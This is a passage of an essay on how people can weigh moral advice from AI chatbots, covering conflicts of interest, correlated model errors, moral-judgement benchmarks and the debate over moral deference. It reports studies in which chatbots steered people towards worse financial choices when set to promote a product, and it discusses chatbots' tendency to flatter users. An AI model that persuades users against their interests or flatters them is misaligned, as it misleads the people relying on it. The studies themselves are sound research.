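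It would be different if the stranger had found your laptop on a sales website whose own chatbot advised you, and the website earned a fee only if you sold to the stranger. Advice that goes against the adviser's interest deserves more attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot recommends selling to the stranger in 95% of the cases where that is right and 85% of the cases where it is wrong. That recommendation then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.12. The chatbot recommends keeping your promise in 15% of the cases where keeping it is right and 5% of the cases where keeping it is wrong, so that recommendation has a ratio of 3.

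Goldman gives an example of how much interests can matter. In a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

### Does it help to know about the interest?

Companies and regulators often deal with conflicts of interest by disclosing them. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested whether disclosure protects people from a chatbot. Participants chose between two funds that followed the same imaginary share index. One charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units and 3%.

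For any given investment, one fund was better whatever the index did. The second fund was better for someone who invested 100 units each round, because 94 × 0.97 is 91.2 while 98 × 0.91 is 89.2, but the first was better for someone who invested 45. Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund for the amount they had invested.

Other participants got advice from a person or from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. A random draw decided which fund the adviser would promote. Some people saw a neutral description of the chatbot. Others learned that it came from their bank, and that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose. Human advisers could also earn a bonus, and the people they advised knew this.

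| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference. About 600 investors used each version of the chatbot, so a large protective effect would probably have shown up. The comparison with financial advisers is less certain because only 200 investors took part.

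The chatbot also misled people who would have chosen well on their own. Among those for whom the fund with the lower percentage fee was better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when either version of the chatbot promoted the other fund.

However, the disclosure was vague. People learned that the bank had a stake in the choice but not which fund it favoured, so they couldn't tell which way to correct for its bias. A more specific warning might work better, although Greubel and colleagues cite another experiment by Salvi and others in which explicitly labelling products as sponsored didn't significantly reduce a persuasive chatbot's influence.

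The experiment also shows why an adviser's competence isn't enough. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. But in the experiment, a random draw decided which fund it recommended, so its recommendation was no evidence of which was better. Doing a few lines of arithmetic would have protected people better than the warning did. For moral advice, the equivalent is to check the claims of an adviser with a known interest and ask somebody who doesn't share that interest, because feeling suspicious while reading probably won't be enough.

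### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time about questions with two possible answers, whichever answer is right. Its recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or 2.33, so if you started with even odds, you should be 70% sure after hearing it. If a second adviser agrees, and is equally accurate and makes mistakes independently, the odds are multiplied by 2.33 again. The combined ratio is 5.44, and you should be about 84% sure.

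If the second adviser just copies the first, it is also right 70% of the time, but you already knew what it would recommend. The ratio stays at 2.33 no matter how many copies you consult.

Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if they adopted only 80% of the guru's beliefs, their agreement would add no evidence if they were as likely to adopt a false belief as a true one. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector. A second adviser's agreement adds evidence only if that adviser is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

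A second opinion can be useful even when it depends on the first. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answers in a logic exam but checks them and catches half of her mistakes. If Beth is right 70% of the time and Chad never spoils a correct answer, he agrees with all her correct answers and half her wrong ones. His agreement therefore doubles the odds that she is right, from about 2.33 to 1 to 4.67 to 1, which is nearly as good as having two independent opinions. Asking one adviser to look for mistakes in another's answer can likewise be very useful, provided it finds them. If a chatbot approves nearly everything you show it, its approval adds little evidence.

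Advisers can also be dependent without copying one another. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken from the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time. One person uses head movements instead, which is just as accurate. If nobody ever misapplies either method, the millions count for no more than the one person, because you could have predicted that they would all agree. This is true even if each of them discovered the strut method alone.

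Chatbots from different companies could make the same mistakes without copying one another, because their developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Statisticians have a rough way to discount partly dependent opinions. If *n* advisers are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *r*, together they are worth about this many independent ones:

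effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Five advisers count as five independent advisers if their correlation is 0, and as one if it is 1. At 0.6, five models count as about 1.5. Adding more models with that correlation hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1.67. The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates but only a guide for yes-or-no verdicts.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people would count as 1.9 to 2.5.

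*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong. On average, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to these questions 60% of the time in one collection of test results and 42% in another, about double the rates the researchers would otherwise have expected, or higher. Two models, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so shared errors may persist as models improve.

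Taking a vote among models can be less accurate than relying on the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

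None of these studies used moral dilemmas, where nobody can count errors in the same way. But the models in the previous section shared a bias towards doing nothing, and their developers all face similar pressure to please users. Goldman warns that a bias across a whole field makes agreement especially hard to assess. If three chatbots all recommend doing nothing, the second and third probably add little evidence that the advice is right.

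The result from Colombia suggests that it's more useful to look for an answer or a consideration that only one of several chatbots offers than to count their verdicts. For example, two might weigh your promise against the $100, while a third suggests asking your uncle whether he'd mind. You can judge that suggestion on its merits, even though only one chatbot made it.

### Whether numbers can still count

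Goldman accepts that near-unanimous agreement among experts may justify trusting the majority, if you have reason to think the experts are at least partly independent. When opinion is more evenly split, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that even this gives too little weight to the number of experts who agree. He thinks opinions that depend on one another can sometimes add evidence. He also thinks that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption, that Goldman's examples aren't convincing, and that going by the numbers is often defensible.

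The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, whose work Barnett discusses, gives a reason to take this view seriously. People often choose whom to follow. If Chad copies Beth only because he has looked into how reliable she is, you can infer from his agreement that she passed his inspection. If a thousand followers each checked a guru this carefully, their agreement could be quite good evidence that the guru is reliable.

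Barnett replies that the evidence comes from Chad's check of Beth's reliability. If you already know that he checked and approved, it makes no difference whether he then takes the exam and copies her answer. I find no conflict here in practice.

 Often you learn about someone's inspection only from the fact that they followed the adviser.

How much a chatbot's popularity tells us about its advice depends on whether its followers checked that advice. In the second experiment by Landes and colleagues, people followed AdviceAI's moral advice about as closely after it had recommended interpretive dance as after it had given sensible advice. These people resemble what Goldman calls non-discriminating reflectors, who believe whatever a source says whether or not it is true, so a chatbot's popularity is weak evidence that its moral advice is good.

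The same problem can affect the people you know. If your friend tells you to sell to the stranger, but she asked the same chatbot first, you may have only one opinion. You could ask what she thought before she consulted it, or what made her agree.

It also helps to choose advisers who will see the problem differently. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) distinguishes deciding for yourself from having a different perspective. Wright shows that no purely formal proof can establish that experts who decide more independently are more reliable, because people who influence one another might agree more often on the truth as well as on mistakes. Wright argues for independence because a group with more varied viewpoints can raise more objections, and so is less likely to accept something false. For the laptop, someone who lost out when a relative backed out of a deal may be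 more useful than a third chatbot.

### Whether laypeople should try at all

Levy thinks novices can't use Goldman's criteria to settle a lasting dispute between experts. To tell whether experts agree for good reasons, for example, you need to know how much they ought to rely on one another. Biologists rightly accept evolutionary theory partly on trust, and an outsider can't easily distinguish this trust from groupthink. Checking interests is no easier, because each side can point to the other's funding, and it takes expertise to judge which funding has distorted the results.

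Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts pass judgement on questions outside their field. Levy argues that novices who try to settle expert disputes do something similar, and are at least as unreliable. In Levy's view, people use criteria for judging experts to extend trust they already have. If you trust a university, for example, you trust the people it employs. Somebody who starts by trusting the wrong institutions can check credentials just as carefully and end up further from the truth. Watson (2025) also argues, in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, that the public isn't equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

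Anderson's climate example looks like a counterexample, since a web search was enough to find the consensus. Levy would answer that the search works for people who already trust Wikipedia and scientific journals, and that those who don't will dismiss the result. That answer seems right about entrenched public controversies, where well-funded groups work hard to look like experts, but it is less convincing for someone who has no settled view and hasn't looked.

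Levy also concedes that the criteria filter out some unreliable advisers, and that a reminder to check credentials or financial interests can be useful. Most of the checks in this section need only such a reminder, because you don't have to be an expert to discover that your friend consulted the same chatbot as you, or that a website earns a fee from the sale. You can learn from these facts that a piece of evidence is weaker than it looked, even if you can't learn which adviser is right.

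The objection also depends on the experts knowing far more than you do. Levy mentions accounts of expertise on which almost everyone is an expert in something, such as getting along with other people. If those accounts are right, you aren't trespassing on someone else's expertise when you decide how much a promise to your uncle matters.

If two specialists disagreed about whether your parent should have a risky operation, you might well be trespassing if you judged between them yourself. You could still ask a doctor who has treated your parent for years which of them to listen to, and why. You would then be extending your trust, as Levy describes, and that trust would be only as good as your reasons for trusting the doctor.

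## Using track records and published tests of moral judgement

You don't need to understand laptops to choose someone to repair one. If one repairer fixed 18 of their last 20 laptops and another fixed 11, you can choose the first, because anyone can check whether a laptop turns on. This is why Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. Good arguments and credentials make it likely that someone knows a subject, but a track record shows how often they were right.

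A track record is useful only if the adviser gave each answer before anyone knew the outcome and a novice can check the answers afterwards. You also need to see the failures, because somebody who guesses 40 coin tosses will get about 20 right and can look brilliant by mentioning only those. The past questions should resemble yours too, since a phone repairer who is good with cracked screens may know nothing about batteries.

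Checking moral advice is harder than recording it. You could save everything a chatbot has told you about promises and still not know which answers were right.

### Fields without a test

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* sorts fields of knowledge by whether outsiders can test the experts. Axe-throwing is easy to test, because anyone can see whether the supposed expert hits the target. Few people can judge an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but everyone can see that planes rarely crash, which is a reason to trust the profession and its licences. Outsiders can't test particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works.

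A cognitive island is a field with no test of expertise that non-experts can use and no link to a field that has one. Only an expert can recognise another expert there. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are among the most likely examples, but doesn't try to prove that either is one. Good moral advisers give good recommendations, but a person with bad moral judgement won't recognise them as good. No field with an obvious test seems to depend on ethics the way nuclear engineering depends on physics.

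The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded from the lack of a test that only people who don't need a moral expert can identify one, and that moral expertise is therefore no use to anybody.

Nguyen replies that this divides everyone into complete novices and experts who never need help, when most people are somewhere in between. A lecturer who has to decide today whether to report a student for plagiarism might ask a friend who usually reaches the same conclusions as the lecturer, but in moments instead of a month. Someone with generally sound judgement who knows they often miss racial insensitivity might ask a friend about a Halloween costume. Nearly everyone has trouble seeing their own faults, so they rely on other people to point them out.

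You can even recognise somebody whose judgement is better than yours. If an adviser keeps raising arguments that you hadn't considered, and you usually accept them after thinking them over, the adviser probably understands the issues better than you do. You are still using your own judgement, but you aren't just rewarding people for agreeing with you.

### How poor judgement picks poor advisers

Your choice of adviser can still only be as good as the judgement you use to choose. Suppose two advisers answer questions with two possible answers. One is right 80% of the time, and the other, who holds some badly mistaken principles, is right 20% of the time. You can't check the answers, so you pick whichever adviser agrees with you more often.

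If you are right 70% of the time, and everyone's mistakes are independent, you will agree with the better adviser on 62% of questions and the worse one on 38%. You will probably choose the better adviser and become more accurate. If you are right only 30% of the time, these figures swap, so you will probably choose the worse adviser and your accuracy will fall from 30% to 20%. If you are right 50% of the time, you will agree with both advisers equally often, so agreement won't help you choose between them.

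Nguyen calls this trap a runaway personal echo chamber. One example is a man who admires instructors in seduction techniques and takes them as moral guides. They encourage him to lie to and manipulate women, and the more he trusts the instructors, the less he sees wrong with it. This can happen even if he isn't lazy or closed-minded. He may be checking his views with other people, as he should, but he used bad judgement to choose those people.

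In computer models by the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner, listening to everybody equally helped only when people's confidence matched how often they were right. Otherwise, it spread whatever beliefs were most entrenched. Nguyen finds no solution, and concludes that advisers on an island can help people whose judgement is roughly sound but can't correct judgement that is badly wrong.

A flattering chatbot could make the trap much easier to fall into. The man in the example had to find instructors who shared his outlook, but he wouldn't need to search if he used a chatbot that tends to agree with its user.

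### Whether morality is an island

Clear cases give laypeople a partial test of moral advisers. If an adviser approves of robbing a passer-by for drug money, or of lying to your uncle that the laptop has broken, most adults would reject that adviser without any training in ethics, though a person with terrible judgement might not. The test removes the worst advisers but can't rank the rest, since both good and mediocre ones pass.

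People can also check some of the facts that moral advice relies on, such as whether your uncle did understand. But this tests the advice less well than a working reactor tests particle physics. A reactor wouldn't work if the physics behind it were badly wrong, whereas a chatbot could predict your uncle's mood perfectly and still give promises no weight.

Your own later judgement may be the most useful test. You can write down what an adviser recommended, what you did and what you thought of the advice, then read your notes a few months later. It counts in the adviser's favour if you now accept advice you resisted, for reasons you can state, and against it if advice that seemed wise then seems wrong now. Recording both kinds of case helps because you may otherwise remember only the times the adviser won you over.

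An obvious weakness of this test is that you mark the advice with the same judgement you used to choose the adviser. You may also defend advice just because you followed it. It helps to include advice you ignored, and to ask the people affected what they think now. Your uncle could be wrong about what you owed him, but he isn't trying to excuse your choice.

Morality probably isn't a true island for everyday questions. Nguyen suggests the name "cognitive swamp" for a field that isn't completely cut off but whose tests and links are obscure. That seems to describe promises between relatives better. Deciding which patient gets a kidney is closer to an island, because few people have made such a decision and been able to look back on it.

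### Scoring models against a crowd

Few people will keep a diary like this long enough to judge a chatbot. Published tests cover far more cases, and the simplest compare a model's judgements with those of many people.

For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts from commenters, or about 32 per dilemma. In one example, somebody with two children could afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but didn't want to. One commenter thought the children came first, while another thought family should help with a once-in-a-lifetime chance.

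The researchers asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given. They compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of each model's verdicts that called it acceptable. If 55% of people and 90% of a model's verdicts call the behaviour acceptable, the gap is 35 percentage points. The average gap was 25 points for the best GPT models, 28 for the Claude models and 22 when the researchers pooled several models' verdicts.

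The models' verdicts were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed. When commenters split almost evenly, the gap between GPT models and people rose to about 34 percentage points. For example, a model would be 34 points off if it gave the same verdict 84% of the time on a question that divided people 50–50.

The study shows that you can't tell from a model's verdict, even if you ask several times, how many people would disagree with it. It doesn't show that models give worse advice on divisive questions. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of 5 points when 95% of people agreed, and 45 points when 55% did. Any adviser with a firm view will therefore score badly on divisive dilemmas, even one that is always right. The same firmness improves an adviser's score on the repetition test described earlier.

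Russo and colleagues also sorted the values in people's and models' explanations into 60 kinds. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Nine values appeared on both lists, but autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Models gave relatively little attention to inclusivity, communication and child welfare. The comparison is uneven, because thousands of strangers will naturally mention more kinds of value than ten models. Even so, the difference is a good reason to ask a few people, as well as a chatbot, what matters in your case.

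### When a high correlation hides large gaps

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a different comparison, led by Matthew Grizzard. GPT-4o and the much older text-davinci-003 predicted how people would rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, and the researchers compared these predictions with average ratings from 940 people. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate moral and neutral acts as better than people did, and immoral acts as worse.

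A high correlation and large gaps can easily occur together. Suppose, on an invented scale from −5 to 5, people give these ratings:

| Act | People's average | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a stranger carry a pram | 2 | 3 |
| Borrowing a colleague's pen without asking | −1 | −1.5 |
| Stealing a bicycle | −3 | −4.5 |

The correlation is a perfect 1 because the model's numbers rise and fall exactly in step with people's. But all three predictions are wrong, and the model rates taking the pen as worse than people do. The correlation is the right figure if you only want to know which of two acts people consider worse, but to know whether they consider an act a serious wrong or a small one, you need the gaps between the model's numbers and theirs.

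The models also repeated many of their scores. Across the 60 situations, one model used 9 different scores and the other used 16, while people's averages took 57 different values. Some repetition is expected, since a model may tend to give round numbers, while an average over many people can come out at any decimal. But the repetition meant that the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

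### Scoring what a model notices

Kilov and colleagues scored skills instead of verdicts. In their second experiment, they hid the important facts of 12 new cases among irrelevant ones. They then had 586 people compare answers from six models, laypeople and nine professional philosophers.

The results imply that a rater judging how well each answer picked out what mattered would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to a layperson's about 41% of the time. The figure was 45% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 47% for DeepSeek's model. The other three, including GPT-4o, did about as well as laypeople. All six models did at least as well as laypeople at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better than laypeople at spotting what further information would help. So if you give a chatbot a long, messy account of a family quarrel, it makes sense to check which facts it picked out before you read its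 argument.

The philosophers did no better than laypeople on any of the five skills. The experiment doesn't show whether they had no advantage or the raters failed to recognise it. The raters were ordinary members of an online panel, and if morality is a cognitive island, people like them wouldn't recognise an expert's answer as better.

The raters also agreed less than the published figure of 73% suggests. That figure is the average share of raters who chose the same answer in a comparison. Each comparison had only eight or nine raters, so the more popular answer would get about 64% on average even if everyone chose at random. The researchers acknowledge that differences in style may also have affected the raters' choices.

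### Scoring how principled an answer sounds

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 language models to six well-known dilemmas, including one about breaking a promise. They then used other language models to sort the answers by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development.

| Kohlberg's stages | What the reasons appeal to | Models' answers | Typical for people |
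|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Avoiding punishment, self-interest | 1% | about 15% |
| 3 and 4 | Other people's expectations, rules | 13% | about 65% |
| 5 and 6 | Abstract principles, universal ethics | 86% | about 20% |

Even the lowest-scoring model averaged stage 5. The researchers suspect that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning in training without the reasoning itself, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

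The high stages alone are poor evidence for this, because a model that reasoned well would presumably reach them too. Answers at Kohlberg's highest stages also resemble what developers train models to say, and the models that assigned the stages had similar training. Kasat and colleagues admit that this could make their argument circular. Each model also stayed at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas, which they treat as a bad sign. But a stage is a very broad label, and an ethicist who appealed to principles about both stolen food and a runaway trolley would also stay at the same stage.

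Their more useful finding is that some models gave high-stage reasons for low-stage choices. This was most pronounced in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, although most models' reasons and choices matched fairly well. An answer about your laptop would have this fault if it spent two paragraphs on the importance of keeping your word, then recommended selling to the stranger because your uncle would never find out. You can check for this without knowing Kohlberg's stages by covering the recommendation, reading the reasons, and seeing which buyer they support.

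### Why researchers want to score reasons instead of verdicts

A test that scores verdicts against majority opinion can reward wrong answers, because most people can be wrong. Snoswell and colleagues warn that majority opinion can also contradict itself. Suppose three people agree that you should sell to your uncle if and only if he is relying on the deal and such reliance outweighs $100. One person accepts both conditions, and each of the other two accepts a different one. A majority then accepts each condition, but a majority also concludes that you shouldn't sell.

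| | Is he relying on the deal? | If so, does that outweigh $100? | Should you sell to him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion. A model that matched the majority on every question would get full marks even though its answers were inconsistent.

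Snoswell and colleagues would judge AI moral advice by what people in a diverse society expect of one another. A reasonable adviser reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, all but one scored verdicts, but only 33 asked for any justification. Only three tested whether models could recognise that they needed more information, and none checked whether a model's verdict was based on the reasons it gave.

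They also want researchers to test steerability, which is how well a model adapts to the moral views of the people it advises. Only 13 of the papers tested it. If you tell a steerable model that you think promises bind even when breaking them would do no harm, it will work out what follows from that view. But they want models to be steerable only within the bounds of common sense, so it should still refuse to help you justify lying to your uncle.

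Russo and colleagues similarly gave models a profile of the values that people usually mention on a dilemma's topic, which improved the match with people's judgements by 64.3%.

Steerability can look a lot like flattery, since both change the advice to suit the user. The difference is whether the model responds to your values or to the verdict you want. You can separate the two by stating your values without saying which buyer you prefer. Even then, someone with awful values could steer a chatbot towards them and get advice that only reinforces them.

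Somebody still has to score the reasons. Kilov's raters had no special training, and the models that did Kasat's scoring may have given too much credit for appeals to principles. Still, scoring reasons seems better for moral advice than reporting a percentage of matching verdicts, because readers can say what is wrong with a reason they disagree with.

### What happened to people who followed the advice

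Another way to judge an adviser is to see how people fare after taking its advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that did this with GPT-4o and 2,302 UK adults. The advice was about health, careers and relationships, not moral questions as such, though relationship questions are often partly moral.

Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a personal problem with the model, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who discussed a problem said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People followed advice slightly more often when the model had their personal details (77.7% compared to 73.6%). Among those with the most severe problems, 62% still followed the advice.

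Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed their hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no difference between the groups. People who had followed the advice about their problem rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot's advice is good, because people who act on advice may tend to report feeling better whatever the advice was.

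This experiment can't show that the advice was useless. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so we don't know how people with the same problems would have felt without one. The researchers relied on participants' own reports of what they did, and they filtered out the few potentially harmful answers. One conversation may also be too short to do much good or harm. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a later study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that exposure to flattering advice over time can affect how satisfied people are with their social lives.

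The well-being of the person who received moral advice is also a poor measure of whether the advice was right. If you keep your promise, you will be $100 poorer and may feel no better for it. A proper test of outcomes would also have to measure your uncle's well-being.

### Questions to ask about a score

If a company announces that its chatbot agrees with ethicists 90% of the time, you would want to know whose answers the researchers used before giving the figure much weight. The panel may have had only three ethicists, or its members may all come from one university and share a theory that you reject. If the answers came from online workers or Reddit users instead, the score measures agreement with them. You would also want to know how often the ethicists agreed with one another, because a model can't match all of them on a question that divides them.

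A model's score also depends on which cases were in the test. If 80 of 100 cases were easy and the model got 78 of them right, it could reach 90% by getting only 12 of the 20 hard ones right. Its accuracy on hard questions would then be 60%, not much better than guessing between two options. Tidy cases can also make a model look better than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly better than laypeople at picking out what mattered in published cases, but clearly worse when Kilov and colleagues used new cases full of irrelevant details.

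The version of the model tested also matters, because a score may not hold after an update. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, researchers asked models whom a self-driving car should save. GPT-4's judgements hardly changed between its March 2023 and January 2024 versions, but GPT-3.5's changed more with updates.

The newest models tested by Russo, Grizzard, Kilov and Kasat date from 2025, so the exact figures from those tests probably don't describe a leading chatbot of late 2026. Zhu and Lazar's checklists and Lee and colleagues' paired dilemmas cover some newer models, but they test whether models identify considerations and stay consistent, not whether the models' verdicts are right.

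Finally, it matters whether the model could have **seen the cases in training**, because it may have been repeating other people's answers. To reduce this risk, Russo and colleagues had a model rewrite the forum posts, then kept only the 7.2% that no longer looked as if they came from the forum. Kilov's new cases came from an unpublished collection, but they were also messier than the published ones, so it isn't clear which change hurt the models' performance more.

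You can avoid this problem in your own small test by using past dilemmas that you never posted online, ideally ones where you and the others involved now agree about what you should have done. Five or six won't give you a reliable percentage, but they may show you what a chatbot tends to overlook in problems like yours.

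## Deciding how far to rely on the advice

Once you have checked a chatbot's advice, you still have to decide how to use it. Suppose it tells you to sell the laptop to your uncle. You could use that answer in three ways:

- As a source of considerations. The chatbot mentions that your uncle may have turned down another laptop, so you phone him to find out. This takes very little trust, because you judge the point yourself, though a one-sided list could still mislead you.
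- As evidence about the answer. You lean a little more towards your uncle because the chatbot recommended him. This takes more trust, because its recommendations have to track the right answers at least loosely.
- As a verdict to adopt. You sell to your uncle because the chatbot recommended it. For this, you need good reason to think that it is more likely than you are to be right about this question.

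The experiments described earlier suggest that many people adopt the verdict without much thought. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be wrong even if the adviser were reliable.

### The case against deferring

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Hardly anyone minds following a map to a restaurant, but getting your views on eating meat from an app seems wrong somehow. Howell thinks there would be something wrong with it even if we knew the app was reliable, so the risk of a wrong answer can't be the whole problem.

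Sarah McGrath thinks moral deference poses a puzzle for moral realists. If some moral facts are hard to discover, some people should be better than others at discovering them. Deferring to those people should then seem "no more peculiar than deference about scientific matters or geography" (quoted in Sliwa 2012, *In defense of moral testimony*). Realists have to explain why it does seem more peculiar.

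Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, offers an explanation based on moral understanding:

1. To understand why an act is right, you must be able to follow an explanation of it and explain it in your own words. You must also be able to reason from the explanation to the conclusion and back, including in similar cases.
2. Hearing the right answer doesn't usually give you these abilities, just as hearing how to swim doesn't make you a swimmer.
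3. A virtuous person typically uses such understanding, and an act has moral worth only if you do it for the reasons that make it right.
4. So if you simply accept someone else's moral verdict, you fall short of a moral ideal.

If a shopkeeper gives customers the right change only because somebody said it was right, the act is right but, on this view, has no moral worth. The shopkeeper may also not know what to do when a customer leaves a wallet behind.

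Sliwa replies that an adviser can pass on reasons as well as verdicts, just as people learn physics partly from textbooks and lectures. Refusing advice doesn't give you understanding either. Sliwa imagines a man, Sam, who can't decide whether to ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child. If he refuses to call a sensible friend, he takes a terrible risk, even if he happens to decide correctly.

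Hills partly agrees. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to do the same. Similarly, some people would do better to follow another person's moral judgement than to use their own.

Howell thinks more than understanding matters. He imagines Urkel, who can explain any moral conclusion but has no moral intuitions and gets his basic judgements from Google. Ursula can't explain much, but she reliably does the right thing and has appropriate feelings about it. Howell finds something admirable in Ursula that Urkel lacks. In his view, a virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together, and a belief taken from an app may come without the matching feelings and motives. You could learn from the app that you should give more to the needy and still have no desire to.

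Hills answers that a belief you reach alone can be just as disconnected from your feelings as one you take on trust, and that a true belief taken on trust may be the first step towards caring. That seems right for a single belief, but less convincing for a person who takes every moral belief from an app.

### The case for deferring

Sliwa starts with ordinary moral advice. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it is fair to ask Tom's wealthier parents to contribute more than Sara's. They worry that self-interest is affecting their judgement, because they will have to pay whatever their parents don't. So they ask a friend and accept the answer.

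Sliwa argues that asking a friend for moral advice is a good thing to do, and that it involves accepting a moral claim because someone else made it. If so, accepting moral claims for that reason isn't wrong in general. The friend may also have had more practice at recognising unfairness. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, where doctors learn to tell signs of disease from harmless blotches by seeing many examples.

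Sliwa thinks that when relying on moral advice seems odd, the problem is something other than the reliance itself. Sam is disturbing because he needed to ask at all. Someone who decides that eating meat is wrong because one friend thinks so is relying on a single opinion about a question on which thoughtful people disagree. It would be just as unwise to trust one art expert when experts disagree about whether your painting is a real Monet. Other people ask for advice only to have somebody to blame.

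The best reply is that Tom and Sara needn't defer. Hills distinguishes taking advice, which includes weighing it yourself, from simply believing it. Sliwa answers that if your judgement is biased, more weighing can make things worse by giving you time to talk yourself out of good advice. If you badly want the stranger's $300, a friend's quick "no" may be more reliable than an hour of your own analysis. This limits the procedure for checking reasons described earlier.

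David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that, other things being equal, you should minimise your risk of doing wrong. Sometimes another person is more likely than you to know what is right, so sometimes you ought to defer, and doing so can even be admirable. Enoch traces people's discomfort with deferring to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgements. We want someone to be moved by a child's danger, not just by being told that leaving the child would be wrong.

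Suppose you make the right choice on some kind of question 60% of the time and an adviser is right 80% of the time. Over 100 such choices, ignoring the adviser would lead to 40 mistakes instead of 20, and many of the extra mistakes would harm other people. This harm is easy to miss because you rarely find out what would have happened if you had listened.

To decide whether to follow an adviser, you need some idea of how reliable it is. If you would be right 60% of the time on your own, and the adviser could be right either 80% or 50% of the time, following it lowers your risk of error only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that its accuracy is 80%.

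### Deferring once and deferring for years

Hills and Howell both accept that deferring is sometimes right, so the two sides are closer than they appear. In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen proposes a default against moral deference that good reasons can override. Refusing to listen can be reckless if someone else is clearly better placed to judge.

Knutzen thinks how long you keep deferring matters more. If a friend told you how far arctic foxes roam, it would be fine to still rely on the friend's word 20 years later. But it would be disappointing if, after 20 years, your only reason for thinking it wrong to hunt the foxes to extinction was that your friend once said so. You can act on advice in an emergency and think about it afterwards.

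In a doctoral thesis, Covaci (2019) similarly concludes that deferring once may be harmless, but doing it repeatedly interferes with your ability to work out what to do. Fileva, in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, defends a moderate case against deferring but rejects explanations of the harm based on understanding, feelings, virtue and autonomy.

Knutzen's distinction is probably the most useful part of this debate for a layperson. It lets you take good advice when you need it, but if you still can't explain the verdict a year later, you have more thinking to do.

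### When the adviser is a machine

Researchers proposed artificial moral advisers before ChatGPT existed. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) based theirs on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, their adviser would consider the user's principles and values. They argue that it would therefore respect and even increase people's autonomy.

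Lara and Deckers proposed in 2020 that an artificial adviser should question users, as Socrates did, to help them think. Liew and colleagues report that other scholars also want such systems to encourage reflection instead of acting as moral authorities. By contrast, Dietrich proposed in 2001 that machines take over moral decisions completely, according to Landes and colleagues.

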